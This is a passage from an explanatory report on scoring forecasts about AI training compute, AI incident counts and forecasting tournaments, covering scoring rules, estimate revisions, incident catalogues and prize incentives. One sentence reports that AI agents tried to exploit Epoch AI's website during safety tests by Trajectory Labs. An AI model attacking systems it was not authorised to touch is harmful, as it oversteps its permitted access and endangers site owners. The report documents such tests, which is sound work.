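The choice of scale can also affect scores through a baseline or a floor. A forecast that is uniform in operations between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ puts 90% of its probability above 10²⁷, whereas one that is uniform in powers of ten puts a third there. A platform that scores its members against a uniform forecast, as Metaculus does, would therefore set them very different standards depending on the scale. The log score also needs a density, which an organiser who has collected only a few quantiles doesn't have.

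### What the logarithm changed for COVID-19 forecasts

Epidemics have the same problem, because a wave can multiply case numbers many times over and large countries report far more cases than small ones. Bosse and colleagues tested how much the scale mattered, using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths that teams had submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022. They compared seven models that had forecast both quantities for 32 locations, one to four weeks ahead, with 23 quantiles each time. They computed the weighted interval score on the original numbers and again after replacing each number x with the natural logarithm of x + 1. The extra 1 is there because zero has no logarithm. (Large training runs are never near zero, so forecasts of their compute don't need it.)

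For a single forecast, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. The rankings changed when the researchers averaged scores over many dates and places, because the scales weighted those dates and places very differently. On the raw scale, their fitted curve for case forecasts two weeks ahead implies that a forecast with a median of 100,000 would have about 3,000 times the penalty of one with a median of 10. On the logarithmic scale, the penalties differed only by a factor of about two and were higher for the smaller numbers.

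The hub's combined forecast came first on both scales. One model, ILM-EKF, did much better on the logarithmic scale for cases because it often forecast too high, and that scale penalises overshooting less. The hub's simple baseline did worse on it because it often gave a sizeable probability to values at or near zero, and the distance from 0 to 100 cases is very large in logarithms. The raw scale heavily penalised models that kept forecasting a rise after a peak. The logarithmic scale gave more weight to failures to predict a wave while numbers were still low.

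These results exclude about 13% of the observations, which the researchers removed as anomalies, and a few wildly wrong forecasts (under 0.2% for each model) that would have dominated the averages. The researchers say a normal evaluation should usually keep such extreme forecasts, which is right because a model's worst errors are part of its performance.

Bosse and colleagues interpret the logarithmic score as a score for growth rates. If a quantity starts from a known value and grows exponentially, the error in its logarithm after t weeks is

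t × (the error in the average weekly growth rate).

On the raw scale, overestimating growth produces a larger error than underestimating it by the same factor. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year for three years, to 125 times its starting level. One forecaster expected it to grow 2.5-fold a year and another tenfold, so each was off by a factor of two a year. They forecast about 16 times and 1,000 times the starting level. The second forecaster's error is eight times as large as the first's on the raw scale, but the two errors are equal on the logarithmic scale. Scoring on the raw scale would still reward honest forecasts, but it would make the first forecaster look better than the second.

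The interpretation suits compute slightly less well than COVID-19. An epidemic forecaster usually knows roughly how many cases were reported last week, but someone forecasting training compute may start from an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three. In that case, the score mixes the error in the starting point with the error in growth.

There is also a case for scoring on the raw scale. Bracher and colleagues, who proposed the weighted interval score for epidemic forecasts, argued that places with many cases should count for more because forecasts matter most there. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on the logarithmic scale alongside those on the raw scale, and they mention combining scores from several scales in a weighted sum. Such a sum is proper if its component scores are proper and the organiser fixes the weights in advance.

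### Averaging easy and hard questions

Taking logarithms puts large and small quantities on a common scale but doesn't make them equally hard to forecast. When a forecaster honestly reports a normal distribution, the expected CRPS is about 0.56 times its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2 powers of ten for next year's largest training run and 0.6 for the largest in 2030, the expected scores are 0.11 and 0.34. The 2030 question would then have about three times as much influence on a simple average of the scores.

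The organiser can even this out by dividing each question's score by a number fixed before the question opens. A natural choice is the score a simple baseline forecast would get on average if its own probabilities were correct. Epoch AI has recommended growth of four to five times a year as a starting point for expectations about compute, so the baseline could extend that trend, with a spread based on how far past runs deviated from it. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, because neither their forecasts nor the outcome can change the divisor. This holds even if the baseline is poor, though some questions will then count for too much or too little.

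Dividing a forecaster's penalty by the baseline's actual penalty gives a *skill ratio* that can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, because the baseline's penalty depends on the outcome. The ratio is easy to read, since 0.8 means a penalty 20% smaller than the baseline's. But suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that compute will follow the trend, giving the baseline a penalty of 0.1, and a 50% chance of a surprise, giving it a penalty of 0.4. Dividing by these numbers makes the forecaster's own penalty count four times as much if the trend holds, so the best report is an 80% chance that the trend will hold, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 50%.

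Evaluators usually add up the scores over many questions before dividing, which greatly reduces the problem. With 100 independent questions like this one, a single outcome barely changes the baseline's total, and the best report is about 50.3%. Bosse and colleagues say that such ratios are, strictly speaking, improper, but that they are established practice and largely unproblematic. They use a version that compares each pair of models only on the forecasts both made.

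Forecasts of AI compute are a harder case because there are few questions and their outcomes tend to move together. If one change in the industry pushed all 100 outcomes off the trend, the ratio of the totals would behave like the ratio for a single question, and the best report would again be 80%. An organiser can avoid this problem by subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it, because forecasters can't affect the amount subtracted and so gain nothing by predicting it.

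### When the outcome is an estimate

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which it designs itself, by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. Epoch AI knew of about 1.3 million in two large data-centre campuses and reasoned that these were about half of the total. In March 2026 it cut the estimate to about 1.4 million after taking account of figures from Amazon (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

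Suppose one forecaster had predicted 1.5 million chips at the end of 2025 and another had predicted 2.4 million. Against the January estimate, the first forecast was far too low and the second was off by only 4%. Against the March estimate, the first was 7% too high and the second was 71% too high. Which forecast scores better therefore depends on the estimate used, even though both estimates are of the same number of chips.

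That was an unusually large revision to one of the estimates in which Epoch AI had the least confidence. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the estimate. Smaller revisions matter too. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%, equal to about four months of growth at the current rate for new chips. According to another Epoch AI changelog, it found in April that one of its totals for the world's AI chips had been about 5% too high because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice.

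A question writer should therefore name the source, the exact figure to use, the date to check it, and what happens if the source stops publishing. A later date leaves time for more corrections, as when the influenza contest waited until July, but delays the scores. The first published estimate is also a legitimate target, as long as forecasters know they are predicting it.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a run of 10²⁷ operations covers much of this. For example, the organisers will consult experts if Epoch AI stops publishing estimates. But the question doesn't specify the date on which the estimate will be read, and the confidence labels don't affect the outcome. An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁷ marked "Speculative" would count as a Yes, even though there is about a 48% chance that the model used less than 10²⁷ if the label is read as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

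A question about the largest run has a further bias, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. Suppose ten models each used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each estimate independently has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value. There is about an 80% chance that at least one estimate will reach 10²⁷, even though every model used only half that. In practice, the same researchers make the same assumptions about several models, so the errors would be partly shared and the bias would be smaller.

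Forecasters who know they will be scored against an estimate will predict the estimate instead of the true value. If the estimate is the true value plus some independent error, an honest forecast of the estimate has to be wider than an honest forecast of the true value. For example, if a forecaster's 90% interval for the true compute extends a factor of 3 either way, and they expect an estimate that can be off by a factor of 10, their interval for the estimate should extend a factor of about 13 either way. Estimates can also vary less than the true values. If researchers fill in missing details with values typical of the industry, an unusual training run will look more ordinary than it was, and forecasters will score better by staying near the trend.

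Forecasters may then study the wrong subject. If Epoch AI is likely to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, they have more reason to study those scores and the method than chips and power supplies. When Epoch AI tested the method on DeepSeek-V2, which had used 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴. If forecasts had been scored against that estimate, a forecaster who gave the true figure would have lost to one who reproduced the error.

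An organiser can weaken this incentive by scoring each forecast against many values drawn from the estimators' published distribution, instead of only their central estimate, and averaging the scores. Forecasters then do best by reporting the average of the distributions they think the estimators might publish. If the estimators are well calibrated and the forecaster knows nothing that the estimators won't know, this average is the forecaster's belief about the true value. But an employee who knows that a secret run used 2 × 10²⁷ operations, and who expects the published range to centre on 6 × 10²⁶, would still score best by forecasting that range.

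## Forecasts of how many AI incidents will occur

Anyone can look up a yearly count of AI incidents to score a forecast, but the count depends on what people decide to treat as one incident. It also usually leaves out incidents that nobody has published an account of.

### What the public catalogues count

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, the source of the figure of 362 incidents for 2025. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives their working definition of an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. For example, they count Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as a near harm. The editors keep a separate list of "issues", which are dangers that haven't yet led to harm.

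One entry can cover a single victim or thousands. Two Florida scams that used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs have an entry each, while Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, has one entry. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. An editor could reasonably record that as one incident or as one per family.

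The AI Incident Database has been growing faster. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 101 new entries for August to October 2025, then 108 for November to January and 148 for May to July 2026. Based on the incident numbers, there were 109 for February to April. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page was Incident 1828, 210 numbers after the end of the May to July batch.

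That entry came from Epoch AI, which disclosed that AI agents had tried to exploit its website during tests run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs. Counts of such disclosures depend on the law and on how willing organisations are to publish them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to report "serious" incidents to national authorities.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident has caused harm, while a hazard could plausibly cause it. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined, up from about 18,935 roughly three weeks earlier, an increase of nearly 30 a day.

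The OECD's total is much larger partly because a warning can count as a hazard. Six of the nine newest entries dated 2 December were hazards, including one about interviews in which Elon Musk said AI could lead to human extinction. A forecaster who expects public worry about AI to grow should therefore forecast a higher OECD count, even if they don't expect harm to increase.

### What forecasters have been asked

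The Good Judgment Open question about healthcare incidents had five ranges and used the OECD's count. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the site's scoring rule wasn't proper, but an organiser can score five ranges with a proper rule described below.

Respondents to the expert panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, estimated the chance that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, the median expert expects a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Someone who held exactly these median expert views would put the overall chance at about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

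Newspapers are unlikely to miss an event that kills 50 people, so this question depends less on reporting than a count of all incidents does. But it only separates "none" from "at least one", so a forecaster who expects one such event and another who expects a dozen can both say 62% and get the same score.

The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts also depend on how many victims report their losses to the FBI.

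### Scoring a whole number

The log score, where higher is better, is simpler for counts than for dates or compute because each exact count has its own probability and no density is needed.

The *ranked probability score* is the CRPS for whole numbers. The cumulative curve F is flat between one count and the next, so the integral becomes a sum:

RPS = the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (F(k) − 1{k ≥ y})²

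Here y is the count that occurred, and lower scores are better. For ranges, the sum runs over the boundaries between them. The Good Judgment crowd's early forecast would score 0.05 if the count fell in the range the crowd thought most likely, 105 to 134, 0.64 if it fell one range higher, and 1.60 if it fell two ranges higher.

Suppose two forecasters both expect a mean of 20 incidents next year. The first reports a *Poisson* distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a known average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so it is also 20. The second reports a *negative binomial* distribution, whose variance can be larger than its mean, and chooses a variance of 120.

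| Incidents that occur | Log score, Poisson | Log score, negative binomial | RPS, Poisson | RPS, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **−2.42** | −3.33 | **1.0** | 2.6 |
| 30 | −4.79 | **−4.03** | 7.5 | **6.9** |
| 40 | −10.49 | **−5.04** | 17.5 | **14.8** |

If 40 incidents occur, the second forecaster will have given that count a probability of 1 in 154, about 230 times the first forecaster's 1 in 36,000. The log score fully reflects this difference, but the ranked probability score distinguishes less between the two forecasts because both put most of their probability far below 40.

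### Why incidents that cluster need a wider forecast

Incidents in a database often aren't independent. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, searched the local press, and then looked for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July came from Kosovo. If a database received all its incidents in independent batches of six, the variance of the count would be six times its mean, which equals the second forecaster's variance of 120.

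News coverage also produces clusters. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some themes is intermittent.

A forecaster can also need a wide distribution without any clusters, because they don't know the average rate. The negative binomial with variance 120 is what a forecaster gets by assuming that incidents are independent but that their yearly rate, with an average of 20, could easily be 10 higher or lower. (The variance is the Poisson's 20 plus the square of the rate's standard deviation of 10.)

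This seems to fit the OECD's healthcare tallies. The monthly counts had a mean of 15 and a variance of 16 from February to May 2024, and a mean of 26 and a variance of 34 in the same months of 2025. Four months are very few, but the counts look roughly Poisson within each year. The mean, however, rose by 75% between the two years. A Poisson forecast for 2025 that fixed the mean at its 2024 level would have been badly overconfident.

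If the negative binomial is right, the Poisson forecaster's 90% interval of 13 to 28 incidents will contain the outcome only about 53% of the time. The correct 90% interval would be 6 to 41 incidents.

### The 2020 West Nile challenge

Another full-scale test comes from public health. In 2020 the CDC and a council of state epidemiologists asked teams to forecast how many people in each of 3,108 US counties would develop severe West Nile virus disease that year. *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge* (Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) analysed the entries from 15 teams.

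Counts like these are hard to forecast because most are zero. In an average year 88% of counties report no cases, while the worst outbreak in a single county reached 239 cases. The teams spread their probability over 15 ranges: zero, 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on up to 50, and four wider ranges above that.

The organisers averaged the logarithm of the probability each team had given to the correct range, with a floor of −10. Because they fixed the ranges in advance, teams couldn't exploit a moving band as they could in the FluSight influenza contest. But the floor gave teams the same slight reason to ignore unlikely outbreaks as FluSight's did.

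The floor also gave a finite score to a forecast that was certain of zero cases everywhere. This forecast would average about −0.58, because it would score −10 in the 181 counties that had cases and 0 in the rest. A forecast that expressed ignorance by spreading its probability evenly over the 15 ranges would average −2.71, so the score ranks it far below one that never warns of any cases.

Both did worse than the combined forecast of all the teams, which scored −0.253 by July. Holcomb and colleagues did better still with a much simpler method, fitting a negative binomial distribution to each county's past counts. Only one team's final forecast beat it, by 0.007, which could easily be luck. Teams that used climate or population data tended to score better than those that didn't, and teams that used mosquito data tended to score worse.

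To check calibration, the researchers grouped all the stated probabilities into bins, such as 20% to 30%, and compared each bin's average with how often those forecasts came true. The even forecast necessarily did extremely well on this check, even though it gave Los Angeles the same probabilities as a county that has never had a case. It gave each of the 15 ranges a probability of one in fifteen, and exactly one of the 15 comes true in every county.

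A negative binomial distribution fitted to past counts would also be a sensible baseline for AI incidents, provided it allowed for growth. The 2020 total for West Nile disease was similar to the totals in several earlier years, but the number of AI incidents will probably exceed last year's level.

Splitting a national total into counties also gave the organisers thousands of outcomes from one season. Organisers could split AI incidents by country or type of harm in the same way, but a busy year for the editors could raise many of the counts together. Holcomb and colleagues note a similar limit: because their data come from a single year, they can't tell whether the forecasts would be calibrated across years.

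### How to reward warnings of a surge

People care most about the years when incidents surge, but if we judge forecasters on those years alone, whoever always predicts a surge will win. This is Lerch and colleagues' forecaster's dilemma, which also came up earlier with milestones that haven't arrived.

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* fixes this by putting the extra weight on possible counts instead of on the years that turn out badly. For whole numbers, it is the ranked probability score with the sum starting at a chosen count, such as 30, instead of at zero. Each term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as "Will there be 35 incidents or fewer?", so honest reporting still gives the best expected score. The organiser has to choose the threshold beforehand and score every year, including the quiet ones.

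Suppose that over ten years, nine years have 20 incidents each and one has 40. A third forecaster predicts a surge every year, using a Poisson distribution with a mean of 40. The table gives the threshold-weighted scores, with the threshold at 30. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast made every year | The surge year alone | The nine ordinary years | All ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 20 | 9.9 | **0.0** | 9.9 |
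| Negative binomial, mean 20 | 8.1 | 1.1 | **9.2** |
| Poisson, mean 40 | **1.5** | 60.1 | 61.6 |

The third forecaster has by far the best score in the surge year but scores badly on its nine false alarms. The wider of the two forecasts with a mean of 20 finishes slightly ahead overall, because it gave the surge some probability and lost little in the other years by doing so.

This score ignores how a forecaster spreads probability below 30, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* by adding the ordinary CRPS to the weighted one, so that all values count but those above the threshold count more. They used the combination to train models of UK wind speeds. In the simplest model, calibration for strong winds improved by 45%, while overall calibration got 14% worse.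 The ordinary CRPS was only 0.09% worse.

The weighted score can't show which forecast is right about the most extreme outcomes. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) cites a proof that two forecasts can get almost identical scores under any proper rule even if they differ in how quickly probability falls as outcomes become more extreme. The paper's own method scores only the largest observations, each divided by a threshold that rises as data accumulate. That could work for an insurer with thousands of claims, but a yearly count of AI incidents provides far too few observations.

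### Late entries and changed definitions

Editors often add incidents long after they happen. Of the first 122 entries in the batch for May to July 2026, only 41 are dated in those months, and 37 are dated 2025. If the figure of 362 for 2025 is a count by incident date, those 37 alone would raise it by about a tenth. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's counts for past years keep changing.

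A question about "incidents in 2027" could therefore refer to entries added during the year or to incidents that happened during it. The number of entries added is nearly final on 31 December, but it depends heavily on how much time the editors had and where they looked. Most readers are more interested in how many incidents happened, but that count keeps rising after the year ends. Snapshots of the database can be downloaded, so a question writer can specify which one will be used to settle the question. Forecasters then have to allow for incidents that will not have been added by then. If they expect 500 incidents and think the snapshot will include 80% of them, their forecast should centre on 400.

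The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A long court case could therefore add several incidents to the OECD's count, even if the harm happened once.

In November 2024 the OECD also began classifying events with language models instead of older software, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. The rise in healthcare incidents between early 2024 and early 2025 spans that change, so part of it may have come from the new method unless the OECD had already relabelled the 2024 entries. The AI Incident Database may change too, because Paeth and colleagues plan to bring its "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards". If the database's headline total began to include issues, it could jump even if incidents had not become more common.

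### When forecasters can change the count

The proof that a proper score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, so a forecaster could affect the count even by submitting only real ones.

Suppose a forecaster expects the database to record between 10 and 20 incidents of some kind and knows of 15 genuine ones in old local newspapers that the editors have missed. The forecaster can assign probability 1 to a count of 25, wait until December, and submit enough of the missed incidents to reach it. This earns a log score of 0, the best possible, because the forecaster controlled the count. The submissions improve the database, but the forecast was no use to anyone who wanted to know how many incidents to expect. An employee of an AI company could instead forecast a low number and keep quiet about a failure.

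Forecasts can also change the count, because people act on them. If a county sprays against mosquitoes because a forecast gave a high chance of an outbreak, it may have few cases, and the forecast will score badly because it helped prevent the outbreak. A forecast of more AI incidents could instead raise the count if it led journalists and editors to search harder for them.

An organiser can exclude editors and frequent submitters from the scoring, or count only incidents reported through channels the forecasters don't control. Forecasters would find it harder to influence the OECD's count, which comes from news articles that software selects, although the OECD is developing its own open submission process.

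## Forecasting contests that award prizes

A contest can use a proper scoring rule and still reward misreporting, because forecasters want to win prizes, and the way the organiser converts scores into prizes can change their incentives. LEAP limits the problem by paying mostly flat fees. Metaculus tournaments divide a prize pool according to scores, and many other contests reward only the top finishers.

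### From Peer scores to prize money

Metaculus tournaments use the *Peer score*, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If three people forecast an event at 80%, 60% and 40% and it happens, their Peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

The Peer score is proper on a single question because forecasters can't affect the amount subtracted from their own log score. Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) uses the same method, subtracting the average payment to the others from each forecaster's payment.

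Prizes that rose linearly with the Peer score would keep this property, but the winner would earn little more than an average contestant. A Peer score can be as low as −691, and few contestants would agree to pay the organiser when they do badly, so the prize at that score could not be negative. In early 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament for forecasting bots, with $50,000 in prizes for 111 entries from outside developers, or about $450 per entry. If prizes had risen linearly from nothing at an average score of −691 to $450 at an average score of zero, the winning bot, which averaged 18.9 points a question, would have earned only about $12 more than an average one.

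Since March 2024, Metaculus has instead added up each forecaster's Peer scores and squared the total. Each person's share of the pool is proportional to that square, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus squares the total to encourage people to answer every question and to forecast early.

It also rewards risk. Suppose honest forecasting would give someone a certain total of 10, which pays 100 units. By misreporting, they could get a total of either 0 or 18, with equal chances. The gamble has a lower average total, 9, but it pays either nothing or 324 units, an average of 162. In general,

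expected square of the total = (average total)² + variance of the total.

A forecaster can therefore gain by accepting a slightly lower average in return for a larger variance. (The payments here assume that the forecaster is one of many, so that their own total barely changes the size of everyone else's share.)

The prize rule that Metaculus used before 2024 was probably worse. It took the exponential of a total based on log scores. This undoes the logarithm, so the rule was close to paying people for the probability they gave to what happened, which is the rule under which the die forecaster did best to report 0%.

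### Does a long tournament restore honesty?

Metaculus describes the squared scheme as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The table tests this for a forecaster who believes every event in a tournament has a 60% chance, while everyone else says 50%. It shows which report, repeated on every question, gives that forecaster the highest expected prize.

| Questions in the tournament | Best report | Expected prize, relative to honestly reporting 60% |
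|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9%, the highest Metaculus allows | 14 times |
| 100, independent | about 65% | 1.22 times |
| 300, independent | about 62% | 1.04 times |
| 1,000, independent | about 60.5% | 1.005 times |
| 300, all with the same outcome | 99.9% | 14 times |

The claim holds up fairly well for independent questions. An honest forecaster's average total grows in proportion to the number of questions, so its square grows much faster than the variance, and adding risk helps less and less. The distortion is also smaller for forecasters who know a lot more than their rivals. Over 100 questions, someone who believes 80% when everyone else says 50% would do best to report about 81%.

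The last row is the concerning case for AI, where outcomes tend to be correlated. If every question has the same outcome, a forecaster has as much reason to gamble in a contest with 300 questions as in a contest with one.

Metaculus gives less weight to questions it thinks are highly correlated. This stops ten versions of one question from counting as ten separate questions, but it doesn't add independent evidence. A tournament with 300 correlated questions may therefore belong nearer the top of the table than the middle.

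Correlation between events can also make an honest forecaster lose. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that can easily be adapted to AI. Suppose progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of several hundred milestones has a 75% chance of being reached if progress is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow. Before the year starts, the honest forecast for every milestone is 50%.

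| Forecast for every milestone | Brier score if progress is fast | Brier score if progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| 75% | **0.19** | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.44 | **0.19** | 0.31 |

Lower scores are better. The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never comes first, because one of the two rivals will have bet on the kind of year that occurs. Adding milestones makes the honest forecaster even less likely to come first.

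### When only the winner gets paid

Contests that reward only first place have this problem even without correlation. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their own proper score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

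*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why a forecaster competing for a prize may not report honestly. Two people forecast one event. One believes it has an 80% chance, and the other believes and reports 90%. If the first person reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead would make them win if the event happens, so they would think their chance of winning was 80%.

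When forecasters compete to predict a number, the best misreport can be only slightly off their true estimate. Suppose three people agree that a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the closest forecast wins. If they all say 50, each has a one-in-three chance. If one of them says 49 instead, that person wins whenever the outcome is below 49.5, which is nearly half the time. Differing from the others can raise the chance of winning, but exaggerating too much can lower it, since saying 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

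Some contestants choose their entries to improve their chance of winning a prize. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one each year on the US college basketball championship. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said afterwards that the winning method combined a model of the games, a model of what other contestants were likely to submit, and a search for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

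Forecasters who can see the standings have further reasons to misreport their probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. People near the top but not in first place have a reason to gamble in the last few games. MacKay, who was leading the 2010 tournament, instead submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculations gave. These turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been copying throughout, so the gap between their scores could hardly change.

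To fix this, MacKay proposes collecting all the forecasts in advance. That would stop people from reacting to the standings, but in the example with 80% and 90%, a forecaster only has to guess what the rival will say.

### A lottery that makes honesty the best policy

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. There are only finitely many possible winners and outcomes but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some changes in a report can't change who wins. Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery:

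1. Score each forecaster with a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier score.
2. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters.
3. Give each of the n forecasters a chance of winning equal to 1/n + (1/n) × (that difference).
4. Draw the winner using those chances.

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance increases linearly with their own proper score, so they maximise it by reporting what they believe. With several questions, the organiser averages each forecaster's chances across the questions before the draw. Reporting truthfully remains the best strategy however the events are correlated, and the most accurate forecaster has a better chance of winning than anyone else.

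A better score raises the chance of winning only slightly. Suppose 100 people enter, the best forecaster has an expected score of 0.85 and the others average 0.80. The best forecaster's chance of winning is 1.05%, compared with 1% if the winner were drawn at random. Even someone who was always completely right while everyone else was always completely wrong would have only a 2% chance.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 100%, but this may take many questions. With 100 forecasters and 300 questions, an average forecaster would expect to win 3 lotteries, and the best forecaster in the example would expect to win 3.15. This version is also truthful only if forecasters think that learning about one event wouldn't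 change their view of another, an assumption that fits AI milestones poorly.

Both versions work for numbers as well, using a bounded score for the mean or the median. They can't use an unbounded log score.

Frongillo and colleagues study a lottery that favours good forecasters more strongly, because each person's chance of winning grows exponentially with their total score. It is only approximately truthful, but it needs far fewer questions when there are many entrants. Even so, by their formula, a contest with 100 forecasters needs about 1.5 million independent questions to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the winner is within 0.05 of the best forecaster on their measure of accuracy. It needs a hundred times as many if the questions come in closely linked groups of ten. These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests may need far fewer questions, but no AI contest will have close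 to 1.5 million.

### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

MacKay gives a simpler estimate for two honest forecasters. Every event in the example has a true probability of 50%. One forecaster knows this, and the other is always off by 10 percentage points, saying 40% or 60%. The error worsens the second forecaster's Brier score by an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck moves that score by about 0.1 either way. Over 100 questions, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to 0.01, the same size as the difference due to skill.

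The less accurate forecaster therefore still wins about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400. If the error were 5 points instead of 10, the average score penalty would fall to a quarter, but the random variation in the score difference would fall only to half. The contest would then need about 1,600 questions to reduce the less accurate forecaster's chance of winning to 2%.

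The York tournament had 64 matches. MacKay won in 2010 by an average of 0.002 a match. A convincing margin would have been about 0.02, so MacKay concludes that the winner was probably lucky.

Real forecasters can take longer still to separate. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compared Las Vegas betting odds with the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on 25,165 baseball games. The betting odds were better, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. (Their method allows someone to check the result after every game, so it demands more evidence than a single test at the end.)

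In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The professionals were ahead by 1.25 points a question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. If 1.25 is the true gap, ruling out a tie would take about 830 similar questions.

With hundreds of entrants, luck matters even more. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 100-question contests among 300 honest forecasters whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. They all gave close to the correct probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate forecasters happened to err in the right direction repeatedly.

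When Aldous raised everyone's error by 15 points, the better forecasters became more likely to win. The simulation also assumes independent errors, which Aldous calls unrealistic, because people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. So the paradox is a reason for caution about close contests between good forecasters, but it doesn't mean that the 100th-best entrant usually wins.

### Leaderboards, repeated entries and the best run

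A leaderboard for language models is a contest even if it offers no prize money, because developers advertise first place. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered up to 297 questions, and Metaculus couldn't clearly rank any of the top ten above another. Their averages ran from 13.2 to 18.9 points, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. Yet the winner's total was 45% higher than the tenth-place bot's, so the winner would earn more than twice as much under the squared rule.

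A developer can raise the chance of a lucky win by entering several bots. MacKay's forecaster, who is off by 10 points, has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions. If a developer enters ten such bots with independent errors, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is 82%. Copies of one model would share many errors, which lowers that figure. But the developer could make the copies differ on purpose, with one bot that assumes fast AI progress and another that assumes slow progress, and advertise whichever wins.

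Running one model ten times and publishing the best result has the same effect, and readers may never learn about the other nine runs. A proper score can't prevent this, since the forecasts in every run may be honest. An organiser can limit developers to one entry, or ask them to name their main entry beforehand. The organiser can also choose the winner on one set of questions and measure its performance on another. Metaculus did this for the match against the professionals, picking its team of bots using only questions that the professionals hadn't answered.

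Transforming a proper score for display on a leaderboard can also make it improper. ForecastBench's headline score is now the Brier Index, which is 100% times one minus the square root of the average Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds say in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader correctly questioned this in the comments. With one question, the index equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who believes 80% maximizes their expected score by reporting 100%. With hundreds of independent questions, the distortion nearly disappears, as it does with Metaculus' squared totals, and the index is much easier to read than the Brier score.

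### What the bot tournaments found about extreme forecasts

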